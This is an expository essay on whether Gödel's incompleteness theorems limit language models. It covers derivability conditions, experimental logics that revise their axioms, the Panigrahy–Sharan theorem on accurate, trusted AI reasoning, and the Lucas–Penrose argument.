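The network's assertions also depend on the text before the question. A network told to answer as a careful mathematician may accept different sentences than it would without that instruction, so each opening text gives its own assertion set and its own T. Pooling the answers from many openings makes a contradiction more likely. The sentences that the network accepts under every opening form a subset of each assertion set, so they are consistent if any one of those sets is. But keeping only these sentences may exclude an axiom that arithmetic needs. In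 an ordinary conversation, earlier answers stay in the context, so the order of the questions can also change the result.

Most language models also have a bounded context. A sentence too long to fit in it never gets an answer, so the assertion set is finite. A finite set can still have an infinite closure that contains enough arithmetic, so the bound alone does not exempt T from Gödel's theorem. But if every assertion is a theorem of PA, then because there are finitely many assertions, they all follow from a finite set of PA's axioms. PA proves the consistency of every such set, so it proves that T is consistent, although T cannot. Finding that proof would require a PA-proof of each assertion, and a long context allows far too many sentences for that.

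The threshold rule has another problem that improving the network would not fix. Suppose a system assigns probability 0.95 to each of ten independent claims. The rule accepts all ten, but the probability that they are all true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so it does not accept their conjunction. The assertion set is therefore not closed under logic. With 59 such claims, the probability of the conjunction falls below 0.05 and the rule accepts its negation. The assertion set then contains all 59 claims and the denial that they are all true, so its logical closure contains every sentence.

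The probabilities in this example can all be correct. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an author who believes each sentence in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. If the threshold and the probabilities rise to 0.99, the contradiction appears at 459 claims instead of 59. Checking the closure of a system's threshold assertions is therefore the wrong way to test its consistency if it reports its uncertainty honestly.

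### The derivability conditions, one at a time

The proof of Gödel's theorem also uses the three derivability conditions. Whether they hold depends on what □A means. If □A means that T proves A, the conditions hold for every T with enough arithmetic, even if the network cannot describe itself.

Let V(A) mean that the reading rule accepts A. This too is a statement about a finite calculation, so the language of arithmetic can express it. If V satisfied the same conditions, Gödel's theorem would apply to the system's own assertions as well as to their closure.

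D1 would require the rule to accept V(A), the formal statement that it accepts A, whenever it accepts A. PA can prove each true sentence V(A) by retracing the network's computation. But D1 requires the network itself to answer True when shown V(A), and the full sentence includes a description of all the parameters, which for a large model is far too long for the context. A short English substitute, such as "you would answer True to A", fits, but the network's answer to it depends on how training shaped its responses to such questions. The computation that produced the answer to A does not force the two answers to agree.

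D2 would require the rule to accept V(A → B) → (V(A) → V(B)) for all A and B, so the system would have to assert that its own assertions are closed under inference. Under a threshold rule, they often are not. If A and A → B each have probability 0.96, B may have a probability as low as 0.92, so a 0.95 threshold accepts both premises and can reject the conclusion. A system that described itself accurately would reject D2 in such a case. Löb's proof also requires the assertions to actually be closed under inference, and in this case they are not.

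D3 would require the rule to accept V(A) → V(V(A)) for every A, including sentences that the system doesn't assert. If D1 holds, all these implications are true, but the rule may still not accept them, because a system could report each of its assertions correctly without asserting that it always does so.

*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) applies Löb's theorem to an AI policy that accepts or rejects claims such as "this model is safe". The paper warns that somebody could choose a risky claim that becomes true if the policy endorses it, and that the policy would then inevitably endorse it. It calls the derivability conditions "a plausible assumption" if the policy's reasoning is sound and representable, but those two properties do not guarantee them. A policy that accepts only "2 + 2 = 4" is sound, and arithmetic can represent its behaviour exactly, yet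 it violates the first condition, D1, because it does not accept the sentence stating that it accepts "2 + 2 = 4". The warning holds for a policy that accepts exactly the theorems of a suitable theory, but it would need separate evidence for a trained policy.

### Smullyan's reasoners

In *Forever Undecided* (1987), a book of logic puzzles, the logician Raymond Smullyan worked out how many of these conditions an idealised believer must meet before confidence in its own consistency causes trouble. On an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, an inhabitant tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the proposition that the speaker is a knight, and let Bp mean that the visitor believes p at some time. A visitor who trusts the rules of the island believes k ↔ ¬Bk, which has the same form as the sentence Gödel constructed in arithmetic.

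Smullyan grades reasoners by what they believe about their own beliefs. A reasoner of type 1 believes every tautology of propositional logic and believes q whenever they believe both p and p → q. A reasoner of type 1* also believes Bp → Bq whenever they believe p → q. Type 3 corresponds to type 1 plus D1 and D2, and type 4 adds D3. Smullyan calls a reasoner peculiar if they believe some p and also believe "I do not believe p".

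| Type of reasoner | Belief about itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I am always accurate" | Peculiar, so at least one belief is false |
| 1* | "I am never peculiar" | Peculiar |
| 3 | "I am never peculiar" | Inconsistent |
| 4 | "I am always consistent" | Inconsistent |

The last result is Gödel's second theorem in terms of belief. A reasoner of type 4 argues: "If I ever believe that the speaker is a knight, I will believe what the speaker said, which is that I will never believe this. I will also notice that I do believe it, so I will be inconsistent. But I am consistent, so I will never believe that the speaker is a knight. That is what the speaker said, so the speaker is a knight." The reasoner now believes k (that the speaker is a knight), notices this, and so believes both Bk (that it believes k) and ¬Bk.

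No learned system with a bounded context is even of type 1, since a type 1 reasoner believes every tautology and there are infinitely many. Smullyan remarks that this assumption amounts to something like immortality. But the argument uses only a few beliefs, and a system that makes just those inferences reaches the same contradiction. Falling short of the ideal therefore makes the contradiction avoidable but doesn't rule it out.

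The visitor can also escape by refusing to believe the rules of the island. This escape is not available for PA, because PA proves the corresponding equivalence by the diagonal lemma. Like the visitor, a learned system need not accept the equivalence. It can answer False or decline to answer, and still accept a great deal of arithmetic. But if the arithmetic it accepts is strong enough, the closure T contains the corresponding sentence about provability in T, whatever the system answers.

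### Not knowing which program one is

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the 1961 article behind much of this debate, Lucas moved directly from machines to theories by holding that every machine is by its nature "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". The philosopher Paul Benacerraf replied in 1967 that Lucas's argument also depends on how the machine is presented. Someone who has the program can write down the sentence that expresses its consistency, but an observer who sees only the outputs may not identify that sentence even after years of watching.

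Benacerraf rebuilt the argument and found that a contradiction arises only if three things are all true of some program W: I can prove that W's theorems include basic arithmetic, I can prove that I am able to prove everything W proves, and everything that follows from what I can prove is among W's theorems. He concluded that I can be a machine, provided that I can't find out which one. He didn't fully trust this result, because his reconstruction relied on the principle that whatever I can prove is true, and in an appendix he derived a contradiction from that principle and a few natural assumptions about proof.

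Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, describes machines that know Peano arithmetic, know whatever follows logically from their knowledge, and know what they know. Reinhardt proved that such a machine cannot know both that everything it knows is true and which program lists its knowledge. Carlson proved that it can know that everything it knows is true and that some program lists its knowledge, without knowing which program.

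In 2013, Alexander constructed the opposite case, a machine that knows exactly which program it is. Everything the machine knows is true, but it doesn't know that. The construction takes axioms for arithmetic and knowledge and adds the statement that program *n* lists exactly what the machine knows. A theorem of Stephen Kleene, which lets a program refer to its own code, provides a number *n* for which the statement is correct. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) contains a similar construction.

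Gödel's theorem puts the two kinds of self-knowledge in conflict. For a machine that knows its program, "I do not know that 0 = 1" is equivalent to the arithmetical statement that this program never lists "0 = 1", which expresses the consistency of the machine's theory. A machine that does not know its program can know the same claim about itself but cannot turn it into that arithmetical statement.

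When a language model outputs "my assertions are consistent", the sentence is usually not Con(T), because nothing in it refers to the model's parameters. Gödel's theorem does not stop the model from asserting this sentence or make it false. Writing out Con(T) requires describing T's axioms, and therefore the parameters and the reading rule. Even a model that could run a file of its own parameters would need some reason to accept that the file describes it.

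Con(T) is also easy to confuse with weaker or different claims. A model may accept PA's axioms and Con(PA) without difficulty, because T is then stronger than PA and Con(T) is a different sentence from Con(PA). A model may also assert that its list never contains both a sentence and its negation. That claim is about the list, not its closure, and even PA can prove the same about its own axioms, since none of them, written in the usual way, begins with a negation sign. But if a model asserted Con(T) itself, and T contained enough arithmetic, T would be inconsistent by Gödel's theorem.

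### How recent papers get from a model to a theory

Several recent papers apply these theorems to generative models without building a theory. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), a paper on using language models to develop expert systems, argues that such models compute only computable functions and so share the incompleteness of formal systems. This doesn't follow, because a program that decides the theory of addition also computes only computable functions, and that theory is complete. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* says that a model generates text one token at a time and so cannot check the logic of the whole text before it is finished. This difficulty is real but unrelated to Gödel's theorem, and one can at least look for contradictions in a second pass over the finished text.

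Other papers include a theory in the definition of the system. Majumdar's *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (2026) defines a generative reasoning system as a class of models, a reasoning theory and an inference procedure. It assumes that the theory is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a program can recognise. Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem then gives a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes, so the sentence is not among the tasks the theory solves. Majumdar infers that it is not among the tasks the whole system solves either, because the theory's tasks are a subset of the system's. This does not follow, since something outside a set can still belong to a larger set. The conclusion would follow if the system could answer arithmetical questions only by proofs in that theory, but a trained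 model has no such restriction.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, likewise models an agent's reasoning as a consistent theory with computably enumerable theorems, and asks whether the agent can establish how far ahead its predictions remain accurate. Ganguly notes that "the error stays bounded at all times" is a universal statement of the same logical form as Con(T), and cites Gödel's second theorem as a reason the agent may be unable to verify it. But PA proves many statements of that form, such as x + y = y + x for all numbers. To derive a limit on the agent from Gödel's theorem, Ganguly would need to show that the statement about errors implies the consistency of the agent's theory, and the proof sketch does not do this.

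*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) attempts to construct a table of rules from a language model with fixed parameters and greedy output. Each possible context becomes a rule that extends the context by the most probable next token, and the table is finite because the vocabulary is finite and the context is bounded. Buono acknowledges that practical models probably lack the expressive power that the paper's incompleteness theorem requires, and that one model may contradict itself across prompts. But Buono counts the model as consistent within a single run because greedy output determines the text uniquely. This does not follow, since a deterministic program can print A and later ¬A.

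Buono then adds a parser or proof checker to supply the missing expressive power. Buono argues that the combined system is consistent if both parts are and the interface between them adds no contradiction, but one part might contain A and the other ¬A. Buono also treats derivability as decidable because a program can enumerate all derivations. Enumeration eventually finds any derivation that exists, but in general it can't confirm that none exists, and no consistent theory containing Q has a decidable set of theorems. The outputs of Buono's table are decidable because the table is finite, but for the same reason it lacks the arithmetic needed for Gödel's argument. The construction also lacks deductive closure, because its derivations are steps of text generation, which need not follow any rule of logic.

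Löb's theorem applies directly to programs that search for proofs and act on what they find. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that its opponent will cooperate. When the program meets a copy of itself, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that both searches succeed for every sufficiently large k, so both copies cooperate. Limiting computing resources is therefore not enough to escape Löb's theorem. The proof needs a quantitative form of D1, which says that if the theory has a proof of length ℓ, it can also prove, in a number of steps polynomial in ℓ, that such a proof exists. The paper establishes this for its formal theory, but nobody has a comparable guarantee about how a trained network answers questions about its own answers.

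## Systems that revise their axioms

When developers retrain a network, the theory built from its answers may lose sentences that it once contained. Mathematicians also withdraw axioms that turn out to cause problems. Gödel's second theorem does not directly apply to theories revised in this way, because it assumes that a program can list the theorems without ever having to retract one. Logicians have studied revisable theories since the 1960s and have found a consistent one that contains all of PA and proves its own consistency.

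### Answers that change finitely often

In March 1965, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold published back-to-back papers on procedures that always have a current answer, yes or no, and can change it only finitely many times for each question. Putnam called the sets decided this way trial-and-error predicates. Formally, a set A is computable in the limit if there is a computable function g(x, t), with values 1 for yes and 0 for no, that is eventually always 1 as t runs through 0, 1, 2, ... when x is in A, and eventually always 0 when it is not.

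A sentence is universal if it states that every number has some property that a finite calculation can check. Goldbach's conjecture and Con(PA) are universal. A procedure can answer "true" to any universal sentence, look for a counterexample, and switch to "false" if it finds one. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, applies this method to the consistency of an axiomatic theory. The procedure answers "consistent" and lists theorems until a contradiction appears. If the theory is consistent, the answer is right from the start, but the procedure never confirms it.

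### Experimental logics

Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories*, used this idea to model a theory that changes over time. An experimental logic is a computable relation H(t, x, y), which means that at time t the system accepts y as a justification of the formula x. The justification can be a proof, a calculation or anything else with a finite code. A formula is recurring if the system keeps returning to it, perhaps with a different justification each time. It is stable if, from some time on, the system accepts the same justification without interruption:

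- Rec(x): ∀t ∃s ≥ t ∃y H(s, x, y)
- Stbl(x): ∃t ∃y ∀s ≥ t H(s, x, y)

The theorems of an experimental logic are its recurring formulas, and the logic is convergent if every recurring formula is stable.

A logic's recurring formulas can differ greatly from its stable ones. Suppose that at time t a system accepts any proof from PA and the universal sentences that have no counterexample below t. A proof that uses only true universal sentences remains acceptable forever, so its conclusion is stable. Each false universal sentence is eventually dropped, but at any time t some remain, such as "no number equals N" for an N larger than t. PA refutes that sentence, so adding it to PA makes every formula provable, including 0 = 1. Every formula is therefore recurring in this logic, although all the stable ones are true.

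*Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* (Hájek, 1977) simplified the definition by leaving out y, so that H(t, x) means that the system accepts x at time t. A formula is then recurring if the system accepts it infinitely often, and stable if the system accepts it at all but finitely many times. This makes it easy to see why the sets of theorems of convergent logics are exactly the sets computable in the limit. Let g(x, t) be 1 when H(t, x) holds and 0 otherwise. In a convergent logic, g settles on 1 for every theorem and on 0 for every other formula. Conversely, any such function g gives a convergent logic that accepts x at time t exactly when g(x, t) = 1.

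For Jeroslow's three-place relation, Godziszewski relies on the limit lemma, Joseph Shoenfield's result that a set is computable in the limit exactly when it has both a definition of the form "there is ... for all" and one of the form "for all ... there is". Stbl has the first form and Rec the second, and in a convergent logic they define the same set. Sets with both kinds of definition are called Δ⁰₂, the symbol in Jeroslow's title.

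### Jeroslow's incompleteness theorem

Some convergent logics have a set of theorems that no program can list, so Gödel's theorems do not apply to them. As a substitute, Jeroslow proved that if a convergent logic is consistent, contains PA and is closed under logical deduction, then some true universal sentence is not among its theorems.

A short proof uses the limit function g. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "from some time on, g(D, t) = 0". D is therefore true exactly when the system ends up rejecting D.

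- Suppose D is a theorem. Then for some k, the universal sentence "g(D, t) = 1 for every t ≥ k" is true. If the system proved this sentence, it would also prove ¬D and be inconsistent.
- Suppose D is not a theorem. Then for some k, the universal sentence "g(D, t) = 0 for every t ≥ k" is true. If the system proved this sentence, it would also prove D, contrary to the supposition.

Either way, the system cannot prove a true sentence stating that its verdict on D has settled by time k.

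This is compatible with the earlier procedure, which eventually gives the right verdict on every universal sentence. The difficulty comes from deduction, because no convergent system can accept PA, all the true universal sentences, and everything that follows from them together. Godziszewski shows that adding only the universal sentences that PA leaves undecided gives the same consequences. These sentences are all true, because PA can refute any false universal sentence by verifying a counterexample.

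Godziszewski infers that the undecidable sentences are not learnable in the limit, but the proof establishes this only for the theory they generate. The undecided universal sentences are learnable, because a procedure can label each universal sentence "undecided" and change the label once if it finds that PA proves or refutes the sentence.

### A consistent theory that proves its own consistency

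Jeroslow's paper also presents a consistent extension of PA that is computable in the limit and proves its own standard consistency sentence. Chao and Seraji (2016) give a construction of this kind in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σₙ-definable theories*. The simplest case works as follows.

1. Start with PA.
2. List all sentences of arithmetic as χ₀, χ₁, χ₂, ..., with Con(PA) as χ₀.
3. Go through the list in order. If χᵢ is consistent with everything held so far, add it. If it is not, add ¬χᵢ.

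The resulting theory, K, is consistent if PA's axioms are true. In that case Con(PA), which the first step adds, is also true. Later steps never introduce a contradiction, because if the sentences held so far are inconsistent with χᵢ, they already imply ¬χᵢ. A contradiction in K would use only finitely many sentences, so it would have to appear after finitely many steps.

No program can carry out step 3 directly, because no algorithm decides consistency. But a trial-and-error procedure can keep χᵢ until it finds a contradiction, then switch to ¬χᵢ and reconsider every later sentence. If we write 0 for each sentence it accepts and 1 for each it rejects, the verdicts on the first k sentences form a binary number that increases with every change. The procedure therefore changes these verdicts at most 2^k − 1 times, or at most 1,023 times for the first ten sentences.

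Con(K) describes K's axioms as those of PA together with every sentence that occurs in a correct record of the verdicts. PA + Con(PA) proves by induction that there is exactly one correct record of each length and that each record is consistent with PA. A proof of a contradiction in K would use finitely many axioms, and the longest record involved would contain all of them apart from axioms of PA. That record is consistent with PA, so there is no such proof. This argument uses only PA + Con(PA), which K contains, so K proves Con(K).

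Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out because one of the derivability conditions fails. Chao and Seraji observe that D1 or D3 can fail for theories whose axioms a program cannot list. For K, we can show that D1 fails, so K proves some sentence A without proving that it proves A. A finite calculation can check a proof in PA. But a proof in K may use χᵢ, which is an axiom only if no contradiction with the earlier sentences ever turns up, and no finite calculation can establish this in general.

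K fails on a sentence λ that PA proves equivalent to "K does not prove λ". K decides every sentence, so it proves either λ or ¬λ. If K proves λ, it also proves that it does not prove λ. If K proves ¬λ, it also proves that it does prove λ, and since it proves its own consistency, it concludes that it does not prove ¬λ. In both cases K proves a sentence and also proves that it does not prove it, so K is peculiar in Smullyan's terms, although it is consistent.

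### What K gets wrong

K is complete and Con(K) is true, but K is not sound, because some of its theorems are false. By Jeroslow's theorem, there is a true universal sentence that K does not prove. Since K decides every sentence, it proves the negation, which states that there is a counterexample. K also proves, for each particular number, that it is not a counterexample. In the proof above, the unproved sentence stated that the verdict on D had settled by time k. K therefore proves that the procedure will reverse that verdict at some later time, which never happens.

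False theorems of this form matter to anyone using K to reason about programs. The claim that a program eventually halts is existential, meaning that some number codes a completed run. So there is a program that runs forever but that K proves will halt. Running the program for any length of time can't refute the theorem, because the program might still halt later.

K can prove that it has this defect. The proof of Jeroslow's theorem needs only elementary reasoning and the consistency of K, so one can carry it out in PA + Con(PA). K therefore proves that it is consistent and that at least one of its existential theorems is false. It cannot prove which one is false without contradicting itself.

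The order of the list, which the designer chooses, also determines what K proves about its consistency. If ¬Con(PA) comes first instead of Con(PA), the procedure keeps it, and the result is a consistent theory that, like PA + ¬Con(PA), proves its own inconsistency.

### What remains unprovable

The Chao–Seraji theorem identifies which statements about a theory's own reliability the theory still cannot prove. It classifies sentences by their alternating blocks of quantifiers. A Σ₁ sentence has the form "there is a number with this checkable property", and a Π₁ sentence has the form "every number has this checkable property". A Σ₂ sentence has the form "there is ... for all ...", and each further alternation raises the subscript by one. A theory is Σₙ-sound if every Σₙ sentence it proves is true. For theories that contain PA, Σ₀-soundness is equivalent to consistency.

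If T contains PA, its axioms are defined by a Σₙ₊₁ formula, and it is Σₙ-sound, then T does not prove its own Σₙ-soundness. For n = 0 this is Gödel's second theorem, because Σ₁ formulas define exactly the sets that a program can list. Chao and Seraji prove the result by adding all true Πₙ sentences to T. The enlarged theory is consistent because T is Σₙ-sound, and it proves of each axiom of T that it is an axiom, which restores the step that fails in K.

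They also prove that the result is optimal by constructing, for every n ≥ 1, a Σₙ₋₁-sound theory with Σₙ₊₁-definable axioms that proves its own Σₙ₋₁-soundness. K is the case n = 1. For larger n, the construction starts with PA plus all true Πₙ₋₁ sentences and puts the consistency sentence for that theory first.

| Formula defining the axioms | What no such theory can prove of itself, if it is true | What some such theory correctly proves of itself |
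|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ (a program can list them) | Consistency | |
| Σ₂ (includes all sets computable in the limit) | Σ₁-soundness | Consistency |
| Σ₃ | Σ₂-soundness | Σ₁-soundness |

Revising axioms therefore makes consistency provable in some cases, but moves the limit up by only one level. If a theory is computable in the limit and all its theorems of the form "this program halts" are true, the theory cannot prove that they are all true.

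Rosser proved that every consistent theory containing PA is incomplete if a program can list its axioms. *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji, 2016) shows that this result does not extend to theories whose axioms are defined by a Π₁ formula, and identifies two published proofs to the contrary as wrong. It also cites the result that the set of all true sentences of arithmetic is the only complete theory containing PA that never proves "some number has this property" while also proving of each number that it does not. Every other completion of PA, including K, must therefore have this defect, however its designer orders the list.

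### Magari's dialectical systems

Roberto Magari independently developed a more detailed account of revision at about the same time. *Trial and error mathematics* (Amidei, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) describes his dialectical systems, which consist of a rule for deduction, a symbol for contradiction and a function that proposes sentences in a fixed order. The system adds the proposals one at a time while it derives their consequences. If it derives a contradiction, it takes the shortest initial part of the list from which it has derived one, drops the last proposal in that part, keeps the earlier ones, and goes through the later ones again.

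The system can later restore a sentence it has dropped. Suppose it proposes P and then Q, and drops Q because the two conflict. If it later discovers that P leads to a contradiction on its own, it drops P and proposes Q again. At each stage the system has a set of provisional theses. Its final theses are the ones it holds from some stage on and never drops again. The order in which the system discovers consequences affects how long it takes to reach the final theses but does not change them.

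Later versions can replace axioms as well as discard them. A q-dialectical system discards an axiom that leads to a contradiction and replaces one that causes a lesser problem. A p-dialectical system replaces an axiom after every contradiction. If a system keeps replacing one axiom forever, the axioms after it never settle, and the final theses are only those that follow from the axioms before it.

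*Trial and error mathematics*, San Mauro's summary of the same project, reports that all three kinds of system have final theses that are computable in the limit. A consistent system whose deduction rule includes classical logic always arrives at a complete theory. By Jeroslow's theorem, any such completion of PA proves a false sentence, whether the system discards axioms or replaces them. Replacement does give new completions, since Amidei and colleagues found a p-dialectical completion of PA that the other two kinds of system cannot produce. They are mainly interested in which sets these systems can compute, and they do not claim to model accurately how mathematicians work.

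### No general test for having settled

A user of a revisable system sees its current verdict on a sentence but wants to know the final one. No program can detect, for every sentence, when the verdict has become final. If one could, we could decide whether the theory proves any given sentence by waiting until the verdict was final and then reading it. But no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic is decidable.

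The bound of 2^k − 1 changes to K's first k verdicts doesn't help much either. After 12 changes to the first ten verdicts, at most 1,011 remain, but there may be none, and the next may come after any length of time. A long period without changes is weak evidence that none remain, because the shortest proof of a contradiction can be far longer than anything the system has examined.

This difficulty bears on the dispute over Lucas's argument that minds cannot be machines. In *Truth and Proof in the Long Run*, Kaså (2017) examines what experimental logics contribute to that dispute and to the question of whether a system can know that it is consistent. Kaså describes such logics, in the abstract of a 2012 article listed on PhilArchive, as rather crude representations of axiomatic theories that evolve step by step.

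K is a counterexample to the claim that no consistent machine can settle on its own standard consistency sentence, but it does not show that a machine can know that it is consistent. K has Con(K) as a theorem because it accepts Con(PA) at the start and never withdraws it. Knowing that K will never withdraw Con(PA) requires knowing that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, which is a stronger claim than Con(PA). K's proof is therefore unnecessary for anyone who already knows the stronger claim, and anyone who doubts it cannot rule out that K will one day withdraw Con(PA).

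### Training as trial and error

A training run can be described as an experimental logic. With the data, the random choices and a rule for reading off which sentences the model accepts all fixed, H(t, x) holds if the model accepts sentence x after t updates. If a program generates the data and training never stops, H is a computable relation of the kind Hájek defined. But Jeroslow's incompleteness theorem also requires the logic to converge, be consistent, be closed under logical inference and contain all of PA, and an ordinary training run guarantees none of these.

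Convergence depends on what the system has to learn. In Gold's model of learning, as *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) describes it, an algorithm receives information about an unknown function piece by piece and offers a hypothesis after each piece. It must end up with the right hypothesis whatever order the examples come in. *On the Complexity of Computing Gödel Numbers* (2023) restates the known result that no algorithm can do this for all computable sequences, even if each guess may be any program. If the sequences come from a restricted class whose programs always return a value, the learner can go through a list of those programs and choose the first that fits the data so far. In general, though, it cannot recognise which programs always return a value. In continual learning, the data may also change, so a model's answer to a question can switch back and forth forever.

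Most training runs stop, and the final network has a fixed assertion set. Even if training continued forever, a network of fixed size that settled on one set of parameters would have final assertions that a program could list. Gödel's theorem would then apply to the closure of those assertions, provided that the closure was consistent and contained enough arithmetic. K avoids this because no fixed program can compute its final verdicts. A system that keeps an ever-growing archive of claims and withdraws some when a search finds a contradiction would match K more closely.

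K is also consistent because its procedure tests each sentence against all the earlier ones and keeps searching for contradictions forever. Ordinary training does not do this. It adjusts parameters to reduce errors on data, so a network can settle permanently on both A and ¬A if nothing in the data penalises the combination.

Adding a search for contradictions to a learned system would help with consistency but would not make its claims true. Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2023), in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, study learners that keep adding claims to support earlier ones, and they expect automated learners to converge on theories that are testable but unfalsifiable. In K, for example, a search for contradictions can leave false beliefs in place. If K wrongly proves that some number has a property, every number checked will lack it, but no finite series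 of checks can rule out that an unchecked number has it, so the checks never force K to withdraw the theorem.

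## Limits that hold for any program, with or without axioms

Gödel's second theorem applies to a learned system only if someone has turned its answers into a theory that satisfies the theorem's hypotheses. A related limit requires no such theory and applies to any program that answers questions about other programs, whether it works from axioms or fitted parameters.

Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California proved a version of this limit for AI systems in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, which they released in 2025 and revised in 2026. The theorem is about three properties:

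- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain by answering "don't know". If it uses randomness, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proofs or on tests, and it may be false.
- A system is human-level at a task if it has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

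The theorem states that a system that is both accurate and trusted is not human-level at deciding whether programs halt.

### A program that does the opposite of the verdict

Let A be the AI system. The simplest form of the proof in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* uses this program, G:

```
procedure G
    if A(G) = "halts" then
        loop forever
    else
        return 0
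```

G can refer to its own code by Kleene's theorem. Suppose that A is deterministic and always returns an answer.

- If A answers "halts", G loops forever, so the answer is false.
- If A answers "does not halt", G returns 0, so the answer is false again.
- If A answers "don't know", G returns 0, and A has made no false claim.

An accurate A must therefore abstain, and G then halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude that G halts, and so solve an instance that A cannot. The argument does not depend on how A works, as long as another program can run A.

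### Random answers, calibration, time limits and retraining

A language model may answer "halts" on one run and "don't know" on the next, and some systems may never finish. The full proof covers both cases with traces, step-by-step records of single runs of A. It replaces G with a program G* that takes a program P and a trace T as input. G* checks whether T is a valid record of A concluding that P halts on every input. If it isn't, G* returns 0. If it is, G* runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the result with "Not" in front.

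If A is accurate, G* halts on every input, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always halts. Suppose some possible run of A concludes that G* itself always halts, and let T be the trace of that run. The output of G* on (G*, T) would have to equal the same output with an extra "Not" in front, which is impossible. An accurate A can therefore never answer "halts" for G*. This last step requires A to be accurate, although the paper states it for every A. An inaccurate A could answer "halts", and G* would then call itself forever without producing a contradiction.

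Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement of perfect accuracy. They call A calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with probability p above zero, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same must hold for "does not halt". They then construct a randomised program that repeatedly runs A on the program's own code to estimate whether p is above or below 0.5. The program loops forever if the estimate is above 0.5 and halts if it is below.

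| Probability p that A answers "halts" | Probability that the program halts |
|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1, because the sampling rarely reaches a conclusion |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 0.99 |

A is miscalibrated in every row, so p must be zero. The program then halts with probability at least 0.99, and according to the theorem, A always abstains on it. But the definition still allows A to answer "does not halt" about a quarter of the time, so the proof shows only that A never answers "halts". That is enough to show that A is not human-level. However, this kind of calibration is much stricter than the usual one, which compares probabilities with frequencies over many questions. A forecaster can be well calibrated in the usual sense and still be wrong about one program written to defeat it.

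Time limits don't remove the problem either. For any number of steps T, there is a program that uses A to check whether the program itself halts within T steps. The program halts if A answers no, and otherwise loops forever. If A is accurate, the program does not halt within T steps, and the proof of this has a fixed length however large T is. But A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. If T is a trillion, A would need about a trillion steps to give the correct answer, whereas people who trust A can prove it in a few lines. The paper derives similar results for planning and for finding a path through a finite graph.

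A developer may be able to retrain A to answer correctly about G, because the retrained system A′ is a different program and G still calls A. But the same construction gives a program that calls A′, and A′ must abstain on that program. Similarly, adding Con(T) to a theory T as an axiom gives a new theory that, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

### Where the human's advantage comes from

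The proof shows that G* always halts if A is accurate, and A may be able to prove this too. Concluding that G* always halts also requires assuming that A is accurate, and if A used that assumption to answer "halts", the answer would make it inaccurate. Another program, B, can assume that A is accurate and solve the problem as easily as a human can. The theorem therefore separates A from any human or program that assumes A is accurate.

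If A always returns an answer, anyone can run it on G, see "don't know", and infer that G halts, without assuming that A's answers are correct. A cannot do this itself, because it would have to simulate its own run on G, which would contain another such simulation, and so on. G* has infinitely many possible inputs, so no finite number of runs shows that it halts on all of them. The proof that it does therefore relies on A being right whenever it answers "halts". This assumption resembles the reflection principle, which Löb's theorem shows a theory cannot in general prove about itself.

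People face similar difficulties with questions about their own answers. McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, imagines a person who can answer only by pressing a "yes" or "no" button and is asked, "Will you push the 'no' button?" Either answer would be false. A truthful person presses neither button, so the correct answer is "no", and the person can know this without being able to say it. McCullough then replaces the buttons with brain probes that light up a "yes" or "no" sign according to what the person believes, and the question becomes "Will the 'no' light flash?" Now the person cannot even believe the correct answer without making it wrong, however hard they think.

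Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they accept that an affected system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Under their very strict definitions, a system falls short of human level if it leaves a single instance unsolved, and it is inaccurate if it could give a single false answer. A language model that samples from its full range of outputs gives almost every answer some tiny probability, so it is inaccurate in this sense and the theorem does not limit it. The instances in the proofs are programs that contain A, and a system used for ordinary software may never encounter one. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems may come to receive such self-referential calls.

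### Lucas, Penrose and belief in one's own soundness

Lucas and Penrose drew a much stronger conclusion from Gödel's theorem, that human minds are not machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, their conclusion would refute both the computational theory of mind and the view that a machine could in principle have all human cognitive abilities.

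In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to answer Putnam's objection that people may be unable to see that the machine is consistent. He argued that if a formal system captured our reasoning, we could examine its axioms and rules and see that they are valid. Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that a simulated brain or a neural network need not break down into axioms and rules that anyone could assess. Craig's trick can supply axioms and rules, but they may be as complicated as the original system.

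Penrose's book also contains an argument that avoids this objection. In Chalmers's summary, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose I know that F captures my reasoning, or "I am F" for short.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. Adding the true statement "I am F" to F gives another sound system, F′.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
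5. But I am F and I know it, so my reasoning has the same power as F′. This is a contradiction.

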